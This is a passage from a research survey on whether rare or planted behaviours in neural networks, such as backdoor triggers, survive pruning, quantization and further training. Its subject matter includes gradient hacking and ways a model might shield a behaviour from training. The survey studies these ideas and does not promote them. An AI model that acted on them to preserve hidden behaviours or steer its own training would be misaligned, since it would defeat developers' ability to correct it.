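| 3 | 3 | 13.9 |

Each row compares designs that deliver the same total signal through neurons that pass on positive values unchanged. Spreading only the last step across several neurons lowers a penalty on squared weights, duplicating two steps leaves it the same, and duplicating three or more raises it. AdamW's weight decay only approximates such a penalty, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that training is more likely to spread the reading of a trigger across many neurons than to build many complete circuits for it. Damage near the start of the circuit could then silence all 100 neurons at once.

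### Could duplicate circuits block further training?

A separate debate about gradient hacking concerns whether redundancy could keep training from removing a behaviour. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* describes gradient hacking as an agent inside a larger network intentionally changing how the loss depends on the weights, so that ordinary training also serves the agent's own objective. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarizes a long attempt to construct an example by hand, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

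In the comments on that post, one commenter proposed that redundancy could protect a behaviour from being changed by training. Suppose two pieces of a network each produce the same behaviour on their own. Changing any single weight in either piece then leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient for each of those weights should be close to zero. The first objection was that training changes all the weights at once and could alter both pieces together. The commenter answered that the gradient has a separate component for each weight, which is zero if changing that weight alone has no effect.

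Leo Gao replied with a short proof. Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the two copies, and let C(f₁, f₂) be a continuous function that combines them and has a slope almost everywhere. For the copies to be shielded whenever they agree, both partial derivatives of C must be zero at every point where f₁ = f₂. Now define g(x) = C(x, x), the result when both copies output x. Its slope is

g′(x) = ∂C/∂f₁ + ∂C/∂f₂ = 0

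for every x, so g is constant. Whatever the copies agree on, the result is the same, which means that they have no influence on the network when they agree. The commenter responded that the proposal did not need a dedicated combining step of this kind.

The proof rules out protection that works for every output the copies might agree on, but not a flat stretch around one particular output, like the steps of the rounding function in Hänni and colleagues' error-correcting layer. On such a step, a small change in either copy has no effect and neither receives a gradient. But a single copy would be just as safe there, so the duplicate adds no protection. Gao similarly noted that allowing staircase functions would make the redundancy unnecessary, but doubted that a network could easily learn such a function and keep it stable. Flatness would also remove any pressure to strengthen the signal, so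 error correction could stop a behaviour's margin from growing.

Without a flat stretch, extra copies do little to slow the loss of a behaviour during training. Suppose each copy contributes 1 to a sum, the behaviour fires when the sum exceeds ½, and every training step lowers each copy's contribution by 0.001. The behaviour stops firing after 500 steps with one copy and after 995 with a hundred, only about twice as long, because each step weakens all the copies at once.

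Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues more broadly that gradient descent leaves no room for such schemes. Each step measures how the loss depends on each weight and adjusts all the weights together. If a circuit worsens the output on training examples, training therefore pushes against its internal weights, its inputs, its outputs and the parts of the network that use them, all at the same time. A later benefit cannot offset the current harm, because each step depends only on the current slope.

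According to the post, genetic algorithms leave more slack because they accept any change that helps instead of always following the steepest improvement. McCourt and colleagues evolved their networks by mutation and selection. They argue that error correction spread because it softened the effects of mutations, so evolution could explore further without the networks failing. This mechanism may not apply to gradient descent, which makes small changes to every weight instead of random jumps.

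Conjecture limits the claim to supervised learning on fixed data and acknowledges that real training departs from the ideal. For example, developers cap very large gradients and average over batches, and progress can be slow where the loss is badly conditioned. Conjecture expects most of these irregularities to be visible to developers who monitor training. It also concedes that its attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand may have failed only for lack of ingenuity.

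The no-slack argument applies to circuits that affect the loss on the training examples. A behaviour whose trigger never appears in those examples needs no protection, whether the network stores it once or a hundred times.

### Three possible origins

How likely a model is to store a rare behaviour redundantly depends on where the behaviour came from. A model that picks up a rare ability from ordinary text needs enough examples for the ability to be worth storing. Redundant storage also requires something that spreads the signal, such as noise during training or a large group of neurons that already respond to the trigger. No result described here shows how widely a language model would spread it, and training probably puts almost no pressure on the model to protect an ability learned from a handful of documents.

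A designer can choose how many triggered examples the model sees, so it doesn't matter how rarely the trigger occurs naturally. But a designer who controls only part of the training data and cannot set the weights directly has to rely on training to store the behaviour robustly. Building a gradient hacker, a circuit that steers its own training, is much harder than making a behaviour survive pruning, so the failed attempts to build one do not show that a designer would fail here.

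The third possibility is that the model influences its own training. It would need some representation of how its training works, a tendency to preserve the behaviour, and a way for its outputs to affect later weight updates. Training on a fixed dataset provides almost no way to do this, but in reinforcement learning the model learns partly from its own outputs, and Conjecture names this as an exception to its argument. Even then, outputs mainly affect which examples the model trains on, not which weights store the result. The most obvious way for such a model to strengthen a rare behaviour would be to produce it more often during training, which would also give developers more chances to notice it.

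## Experiments on error correction and self-repair inside networks

According to the theory, a network could protect a rare behaviour by spreading each feature over several shared neurons and by removing errors between layers. Researchers have looked for both mechanisms, first in toy networks small enough to analyse in detail and then in language models.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

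*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test case that later toy experiments reuse. A network receives 100 numbers, most of them zero, and must apply the same function to each, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. One neuron can do this for one number, but the network has only 50 neurons. If it computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest, its squared error would average 0.083 per nonzero input. The trained network had a lower error, which suggests that the functions shared neurons. Braun and colleagues were cautious about this interpretation because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should.

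Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side path that carries the inputs past the neurons. This path slightly mixes the inputs together, and the network lowered its error by dealing with the mixture instead of computing extra functions. The advantage grew with stronger mixing, up to a point, and was absent without it. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, its error immediately returned to 0.083.

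Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the side path in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. With the usual squared error, their network still learned only half the features. They then trained on the average fourth power of the error, called an L⁴ loss. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much loss as 100 errors of 0.1. Under fourth powers, it adds as much as 10,000 of them, so computing every function slightly inaccurately gives a lower loss than computing only half of them. The network trained this way computed all 100 functions about equally well. The best alternative without shared neurons had 26 times the loss. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

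Each feature in the L⁴ network switches on a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. To check that the codeword identifies the feature, the researchers took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every case, the network's strongest output was the one for the second feature. Hand-designed codewords of five neurons each, chosen to overlap as little as possible, worked nearly as well as the trained network's, with 1.12 times the loss.

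The redundancy r is therefore about 5.5. Deleting one neuron should weaken about 11 features by roughly a fifth each, whereas in the squared-error network it would erase a feature completely. In the earlier simple deletion model, with 20 percent of neurons deleted and a cutoff of ½, a five-neuron codeword fails about 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single neuron. This modest gain comes from the arrangement alone. The network has only one hidden layer, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper ones would develop error-correcting layers like those of Hänni and colleagues.

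Borobia and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with 400 small networks. After training on squared error, no linear rule could reliably read every feature, even when only one was active. After L⁴ training, a linear rule could do so with up to four active features in the narrowest networks and up to ten in the widest.

All 100 features in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiment were equally common, so it does not show what happens to a rare one. A rough calculation suggests that the choice of loss matters for rare features too. Ignoring a feature of size 1 that appears in one input in a million adds 0.000001 to the average loss, whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. Suppose that storing the feature adds a constant error to one other output. Storing it then lowers the average loss only if that error is below 0.001 under squared error, or below about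 0.03 under fourth powers. Language models train on a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct next token, and the toy results do not settle which solution this loss would produce.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* offers some direct evidence of shared weights in a trained model. It follows up the toy model of Olah and colleagues with a one-layer network of 2.9 million weights, rewritten as 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. All of these connections pass through only 256 numbers, so training cannot set each one independently. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes the continuation "utions", which never follows it in the training text. Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But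 the researchers averaged each connection's effect over ordinary training text, so a connection that mattered only for a one-in-a-million trigger would also have ranked near the bottom.

### Activation plateaus

Each layer of a language model adds to a running total. *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that when an experimenter gradually changes this total from its value for one prompt to its value for another, activations in later layers typically stay almost constant for most of the way and then switch abruptly. These flat stretches, called activation plateaus, resemble the steps of Hänni and colleagues' rounding function.

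Training creates stable regions, where small changes to a model's activations barely affect its output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found no such regions in randomly initialized models, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. However, a stable region by itself is weak evidence of error correction for superposition, because any network that answers ordinary text correctly has to ignore small irrelevant differences between inputs, whether or not its features share neurons.

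Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim devised a more specific test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. A network that computes in superposition needs to suppress interference, which consists of small amounts of many features at once. But it has to let through a change along a single feature's direction, because that change may be a real signal. The network should therefore react sooner to a push along one feature than to an equally large push along a mixture of features.

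They took the running total at layer 2, rotated it toward a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far this moved the running total at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less responsive direction could cause, using the median over 30 short prompts. They measured the angle for each direction alone and for mixtures of the two, then fitted an exponent p to the results:

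(s cos φ / s₁)^p + (s sin φ / s₂)^p = 1

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sines of the angles at which the plateau breaks for each direction alone, s is the sine for the mixture, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives s/s₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). At p = 2 this ratio is 1, so only the size of the push matters. For very large p it approaches 1.41, and the plateau then breaks only when the push along one of the two directions is large enough by itself.

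An exponent of 2 would also rule out protecting many features. The response would then depend on a weighted sum of squares, and any such sum over d numbers reduces to d perpendicular directions, each with its own sensitivity. Superposition requires singling out more than d directions, which such a sum cannot do. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B and for a toy network that corrects errors in features the researchers know. The last column follows from the formula.

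| Directions | Median p | Extra push needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components (where activations vary most) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Found by searching for the largest downstream effect | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Found by a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into candidate features) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| True features of the toy network | 3 to 3.4 | 12 to 15% |

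A contrastive direction is the average difference between activations on paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used 33 of them, covering concepts, natural languages and programming languages. Their mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and different layers and methods. As a strict control, they averaged the differences between randomly paired prompts, which gave a median exponent of 2.02.

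The difference from 2 is consistent but small, since a mixture of two contrastive directions needs less than 5 percent more push than one alone. The true p may be higher, because p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the researchers deliberately misaligned their directions with the toy network's real features, to a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and contrastive directions are probably misaligned too. Interference also involves many features, not just two. If the formula held for an equal mixture of 100 directions, far more than the pairs they measured, the extra push at p = 2.3 would be 35 percent.

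Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations. For example, the activations of ordinary text might lie near a curved surface, and the network might return any stray activation to that surface without treating individual features specially. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high p that did not behave like features. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) assembled artificial activations from a sparse autoencoder's features and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. If plateaus protected every combination of features, the artificial activations should have had them too, unless the autoencoder's features were too inaccurate.

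Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found signs that models move activations toward familiar regions. They inserted artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones. Natural activations grow from layer to layer, but at many layers the artificial ones initially shrank, then grew at nearly the natural rate after several more layers. The researchers interpret this as gradual correction toward basins, regions in which nearby activations stay close together. In one model, moving a single token's activation into a "refusal" basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

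The basins may differ in size. Finlayson and colleagues compared English, Chinese and Greek and found that the English basin was much larger than the other two. English was also the main language of the training data. Three languages are too few to establish a rule, but if rarer features generally have smaller basins, a smaller error would be enough to push a rare behaviour's activation across a boundary.

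Error correction can also suppress a rare behaviour. If damage has reduced the French trigger's signal to 0.3, an intact rounding step will round it down to 0.

### Self-repair after removing a component

Plateaus concern small changes, but in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of removing a whole attention layer's output. They used a 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured the change in the logit, or raw score, of the answer that the intact model preferred.

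If the other layers had not changed, the score would have dropped by the removed layer's contribution. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where changes elsewhere in the model offset about 70 percent of that drop. Some of this came from a later attention layer that increased its own contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score but lowered it less when it was already lower.

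Earlier researchers found backup components in the small model GPT-2 and suspected that dropout was responsible, since it trains a network to work with parts missing. Chinchilla also shows self-repair but was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. McGrath and colleagues point out that the model never loses a layer in normal use, so self-repair seems to waste weights. They conjecture, but do not test, that training itself occasionally breaks components, so a network with backups learns better. Training would then produce redundancy that the loss does not directly reward.

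In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of single attention heads instead of whole layers and used a broad sample of pretraining text, a million tokens for some models. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's score and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was hardly any, and on others the model did better without the head.

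Possibly 30 percent of the repair involved no backup component. Before computing its scores, a language model divides the running total by a number proportional to the total's length. Replacing a useful head's output usually shortens the total, so the division enlarges everything else in it. If the length falls from 10 to 9.8, a score of 15 rises by about 0.3, which would account for all the self-repair in the example above.

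*Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) describes another kind of repair that does not depend on a spare copy. Some heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of a word that earlier heads have copied from the prompt. When the researchers removed the copying heads, there was less to suppress, and two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of the resulting self-repair. Such heads reduce the effect of losing a component, but they could not produce the answer if every copying head were gone.

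*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests a more general form of redundancy, in which the running total of layer outputs lets training build many shallow subnetworks side by side, so the output depends less on any single path. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found correction even in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution partly reversed that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and the reversal grew stronger as the earlier contribution did. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of this reversal after 5 percent of pretraining, but it had begun to appear by 21 percent.

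The two families without this pattern, GPT-2 and Phi, both use dropout. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the pattern's absence, although they did not train matched models with and without it. They interpret the reversals as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing unsuitable ones. This removal might limit an error introduced by damage, but it would not necessarily restore a lost feature.

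### From changed activations to changed weights

These experiments changed activations or removed components and left the weights of all later layers intact. Damaging the weights of a single layer has much the same effect. If pruning changes a layer's weights from W to W + D, its output on an input x changes from Wx to Wx + Dx. The extra term Dx affects later layers just as it would if an experimenter had added it to the output directly. Plateaus and self-repair should therefore help against mild damage to one early layer.

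Compression, however, usually changes every layer, including the ones that correct errors. Errors in the last layers also have few or no later layers to repair them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's thresholds come from intact models, and pruning could lower them.

A larger gap is that the language-model experiments used common material, such as web text, encyclopedia articles and well-known facts. A model sees many sentences about sports during training, so it has many chances to learn more than one route to "baseball", but it may learn only one route from a rare eight-character string to French. None of these experiments measured whether a rarely triggered behaviour survives a change in the weights. They make robust storage more plausible, but they don't show that rare behaviours benefit from it.

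### Superposition and adversarial examples

In toy networks, superposition generally increases vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a mistake. Sharing neurons therefore does not make networks robust in general. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks to pass 100 features through 20 neurons and varied how rare the features were. Rarer features led to more superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable to changes a tenth the size of the input, although vulnerability dipped where features settled into opposite pairs.

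An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with the target, so that their interference adds up instead of cancelling. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on small networks from the arrangement of their features. Attacks found by an ordinary search algorithm closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The share of attacks on one network that also worked on another, separately trained network rose from 5 to 98 percent as their feature arrangements became more similar. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though networks can also be vulnerable for other reasons.

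The relationship is less clear in larger networks. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of image classifiers trained to resist attacks more accurately than those of ordinary classifiers, which is indirect evidence of less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly an autoencoder's activity was distributed. By this measure, when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, training against attacks increased superposition while making the network more robust. It reduced superposition when the task was hard or the network small. Dropout also reduced superposition, which fits McCourt and colleagues' finding that networks evolved under noise tend to separate their functions. Training for robustness therefore need not produce shared storage.

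A change in the weights could do the same kind of harm as an adversarial input if the errors it caused all pushed one reading in the same direction. Someone who knows how a trigger's feature overlaps with others could construct such a change.

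## Measurements: what pruning and quantization remove first

Researchers have measured what pruning and quantization remove from ordinary models, those without deliberately planted behaviours. If rare knowledge usually disappears before common knowledge, we might expect a rarely triggered behaviour to disappear early too.

### Images on which pruned networks change their answer

The first careful measurements used image classifiers. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks from scratch at each of several sparsity levels, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, average accuracy fell only from 76.7 percent without pruning to 72.6 percent at 90 percent sparsity. The researchers then looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer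 differed from that of the intact networks. At 90 percent sparsity, these made up 10.3 percent of the ImageNet test images, 16.2 percent of a set of celebrity portraits and 2.2 percent of CIFAR-10, a simpler set with ten classes.

The affected images were hard even for intact networks, which classified only 39.8 percent of the affected ImageNet images correctly. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44 percent of the affected images required telling apart very similar classes, compared with 9 percent of the others, and that 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the others. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning harms the long tail of less frequent cases, but their human study measured the images' difficulty and ambiguity, which is only indirect evidence of how often the networks had seen similar images.

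Some of the changes probably have nothing to do with pruning. Rounding to 16 bits barely alters a network, yet it affected 2,019 ImageNet images, compared with 5,136 at 90 percent sparsity. Pruning 90 percent of the weights significantly changed the relative accuracy of 637 of the 1,000 classes, while 8-bit rounding did so for 119 to 144 and 16-bit rounding for 58. About 50 classes would show a significant change by chance. Heavy pruning therefore affected classes much more unevenly than 8-bit rounding did.

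Medical images allow a more direct test, because some diseases have far fewer training examples than others. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports that accuracy on rarer diseases generally fell earlier and further as sparsity rose, across several datasets, architectures and pruning methods. The proposed reason is that a network sees common diseases often enough to represent them redundantly. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because they show only a correlation with frequency.

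### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model can answer a question from its weights or from information in the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared these two abilities in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, using SparseGPT and Wanda to prune six models with up to 33 billion weights. The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5 percent of the original.

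| Task | Test | Highest sparsity level |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Recall a fact | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Find the answer in a supplied text | TriviaQA with evidence | 50% |
| Find the answer in a supplied text | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Follow a supplied text that contradicts a known fact | DissentQA | 70% |
| Learn a simple rule from examples in the prompt | Artificial data | 60% |

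Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same contrast, so recalling many facts seems to require many weights, whether a model is pruned or starts small. Almost any text gives a model practice in using its context, while few texts mention a given piece of trivia. The result is therefore consistent with models first losing what is rare in their training data, though facts and skills also differ in other ways.

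An ability can survive 60 percent sparsity without being stored redundantly if it depends on a few weights with high pruning scores, even when the network has only one copy of each. Jin and colleagues conclude that a remarkably small set of weights is enough for learning from the prompt.

Pruning and quantization sometimes damage reasoning before factual recall. In *UniComp* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion weights kept 83.7 percent of its performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests after pruning with Wanda, but only 40.2 percent on reasoning tests. Multiple-choice questions are easier to answer with a weakened memory because the model only has to rank the correct answer above a few others. Reasoning is vulnerable because errors accumulate over many steps. If pruning lowers the reliability of each step from 99 to 95 percent, the chance of completing ten steps correctly falls from 90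 to 60 percent. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that rounding barely affected scores on the two easiest levels of a mathematics test but lowered them much more on the three harder ones. A rare behaviour that needs many steps could therefore fail early for reasons unrelated to its rarity.

### How much room is left for copies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model's weights hold. They trained models with up to half a billion weights on biographies of invented people. Because they chose every fact at random, they could count the information in bits. A birth date has 67,200 possible values, so it carries about 16 bits, and a whole biography carries 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

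When the models were trained on each fact 1,000 times, in varying words, they stored about 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures they stored about 1. All the facts in these runs were equally frequent. In another experiment, seven eighths of the training text described people who almost never appeared again. After 100 exposures, the model stored about 20 times less knowledge about the people who did recur than it would have without that text. Starting every biography of a recurring person with a special token reduced that factor to 2. A trigger phrase that appears in every doctored document might help a model learn a backdoor in the same way, although Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this.

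Rounding the finished models to 8 bits barely affected their knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. Rounding moved the weights away from the values that encoded the facts. A shortage of space does not explain the loss, because a 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of knowledge.

Storage this dense leaves little room for redundancy on average. If 2 bits per weight is the limit and a model keeps r copies of every fact, it can hold at most 2/r bits of distinct facts per weight. A model that already holds 2 bits of distinct facts per weight can therefore keep only one copy of each fact. Removing half its weights must then destroy about half its knowledge, unless the remaining weights can hold more than 2 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li add that removing the last layer of a nearly full model can erase much more than that layer's share of the facts.

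Even with a limit on the average, a nearly full network could store one rare behaviour very redundantly, though it could not store everything that way. For example, if a behaviour takes 1,000 bits to specify and the network stores it 100 times, the copies take up 100,000 bits. That is 0.0006 percent of the 16 billion bits that a model with 8 billion weights could hold at 2 bits per weight. The limit is uncertain, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight.

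Low precision reduces a model's stored knowledge more when the model has too much to learn. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models whose main weights could take only three values. With 25 million weights and more biographies than it could store, such a model ended with 9 percent of the knowledge of a full-precision model. With a third as many people to learn, it ended with 49 percent. Part of the loss came from unstable training, in which the overloaded models learned the facts and then lost most of them as the learning rate fell. Keeping the rate high until just before the end increased the knowledge they finally stored by a factor of 2.7.

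Standard measures showed little of this damage. Perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well, was only 1.6 times that of the full-precision model, while the knowledge gap was elevenfold. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also tried rounding finished models to fewer than 4 bits, and no method they tested left measurable knowledge.

### Rare words, facts and languages in recent models

The clearest recent evidence that rare knowledge goes first comes from small models. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 quantized models, in a format popular on personal computers, on 429 rare English words. Each model had to use every word in sentences and also define it. At the lowest precision tested, usually about 2.6 bits per weight, all eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost between 20 and 67 percent of their correct definitions. For several models the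 researchers repeated the test with 100 common words:

| Model | Weights | Change for rare words | Change for common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-700M | 0.7 billion | −42% | +4% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 1.0 billion | −44% | −12% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.2 billion | −49% | −8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | −61% | −30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | −67% | −37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | −14% | +4% |

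Rarity also mattered among the rare words. The Granite model lost 57 percent of its correct definitions in the rarest third of the list and 37 percent in the least rare third. It often still used words it could no longer define. After rounding, it output a statement that "dirge" was not an official English word but still generated the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

Size and precision made a large difference. Most models with at least 3 billion weights lost no more than 14 percent of their rare-word definitions, although three of those with 3 to 4 billion weights stopped producing usable output. At 4 bits, the standard version caused no significant loss in any model with at least 1 billion weights. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 76 combinations of model and rounding method, likewise found that the number of bits alone does not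 determine the damage.

For facts about people, places and works, the pattern can reverse. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion weights and sorted questions from the PopQA test by the popularity of their subjects. The models remained most accurate on popular subjects but lost a larger share of their original accuracy there. When the researchers zeroed half the weights in a fixed pattern, the share of original accuracy that the models kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher on obscure subjects than overall. With most 4-bit methods, the differences were at most about 5 points. On a second test, the ordering was less consistent.

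Lucky guesses could produce some of this reversal. Suppose a model gets 15 percent of obscure questions and 45 percent of popular ones right, and 8 percentage points of each score come from guesses that compression does not change. If compression erases half of the real knowledge in both groups, the model keeps 77 percent of its accuracy on obscure questions and only 59 percent on popular ones. Wu and colleagues do not separate guesses from knowledge.

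Two experiments with a different design rounded only a lookup table that holds part of the model's knowledge, and both found larger losses for obscure subjects. In *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), reducing the table to 1 bit lowered accuracy on PopQA by 6.2 percentage points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) also found that new errors were more likely for less popular subjects. A model may store popular facts both in the table and in its ordinary weights, which would protect them when only the table is damaged. Neither result shows what happens when every layer is compressed.

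Quantization often does more harm to languages with little training text, especially at very low precision. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) tested 55 languages on models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. Four-bit rounding often preserved translation quality for well-represented languages and large models, but less common languages lost much more, particularly at 2 bits. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) found that 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 failed to give valid answers in some poorly represented languages and some non-Latin scripts. But *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate loss of multilingual performance from a method that uses a sample text to decide which weights get more bits.

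A rounded model may retain much of the language ability it appears to have lost. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found that in models with fewer than 4 billion weights, 3-bit rounding raised perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Adding a small trained correction for each language, equal in size to 0.12 percent of the model's weights, removed 70 to 83 percent of the perplexity gap for languages in non-Latin scripts. A correction that small could hardly contain a whole language, so the rounded model must still have held most of it. But the correction recovered only 17 to 28 percent of the lost accuracy on a knowledge test, which suggests that individual facts were harder to restore.

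### Does longer training make models more fragile?

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that rounding a model's weights raised the loss more in models trained on more data. It proposed that longer training may fill the weights with more information, so that they tolerate less damage. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints.

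Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute most of the effect to the learning rate. They tracked openly documented models with up to 32 billion weights over up to 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3 (3 billion weights), the damage from 4-bit rounding rose early, then stayed nearly constant for most of about 10 trillion tokens. It jumped only when the developers lowered the learning rate near the end. They also trained their own 160-million-weight model on amounts of text ranging from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and the damage was similar each time after they lowered the learning rate at the end. The amount of training data is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in these models.

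Data can still matter, at least in very small models. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that rounding to 4 bits did much more damage to OLMo models with 60 million weights as their training data increased from 12 to 192 billion tokens. Training them to settle where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss made the damage two to three times smaller at the high end of that range. The largest of these runs used 3,200 tokens per weight. SmolLM3 had seen about as many tokens per weight before its learning rate fell, without a similar rise in damage, so the ratio of data to weights does not determine fragility by itself.

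These studies mostly measured average loss on ordinary text, so they reveal little about a behaviour whose trigger hardly ever occurs there.

### Seldom seen and seldom triggered

"Rare" can mean that a model saw something only a few times in training, or that few inputs trigger it in use. In natural text the two usually go together, because few users ask about facts that few documents mention. A backdoor, however, can be common in training but rare in use. Gaperon's Latin trigger had about 25 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li used to fill their models, yet ordinary users would almost never type it.

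The two kinds of rarity create different weaknesses. A model that saw a fact only a few times may have learned it weakly, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Intensive training can avoid this by making the intended output very likely. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) found across six models that rounding changes the probabilities of the top-ranked next tokens least. A backdoor with a very likely output may therefore tolerate rounding better than an obscure fact, if the model still detects the trigger. But intensive training does not add the trigger to the sample text that a pruning method uses to score weights.

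Some evidence suggests that rarely used parts of a network survive pruning. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on models before and after pruning and looked for matching features. After magnitude pruning removed 30 percent of the weights of a 1-billion-weight Gemma model, 76.0 percent of the most rarely active fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6 percent of the most frequently active fifth. However, autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4 percent of their features. Rarely active features also change less during an autoencoder's training, so some matches may only reflect the autoencoders' common starting point. In addition, features with good matches affected the model's output no more than features without them.

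Memorised passages are closer to a triggered behaviour, because an exact opening of a few dozen tokens makes the model continue word for word. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing attention heads that mattered little on a language test reduced the number of passages that GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models could reproduce, while largely preserving their general performance. The pruning did not target these passages, so this is direct evidence that compression can remove rarely triggered behaviours without much visible loss of general performance. But in one setting, the pruned GPT-2-XL could still continue 473 passages from their first 32 tokens.

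## Experiments on planted backdoors: pruning, quantization and further training

A planted backdoor is the closest available test of whether a rarely triggered capability survives damage. The early experiments also tested an idea about where a network stores such behaviour.

### Backdoors in idle neurons

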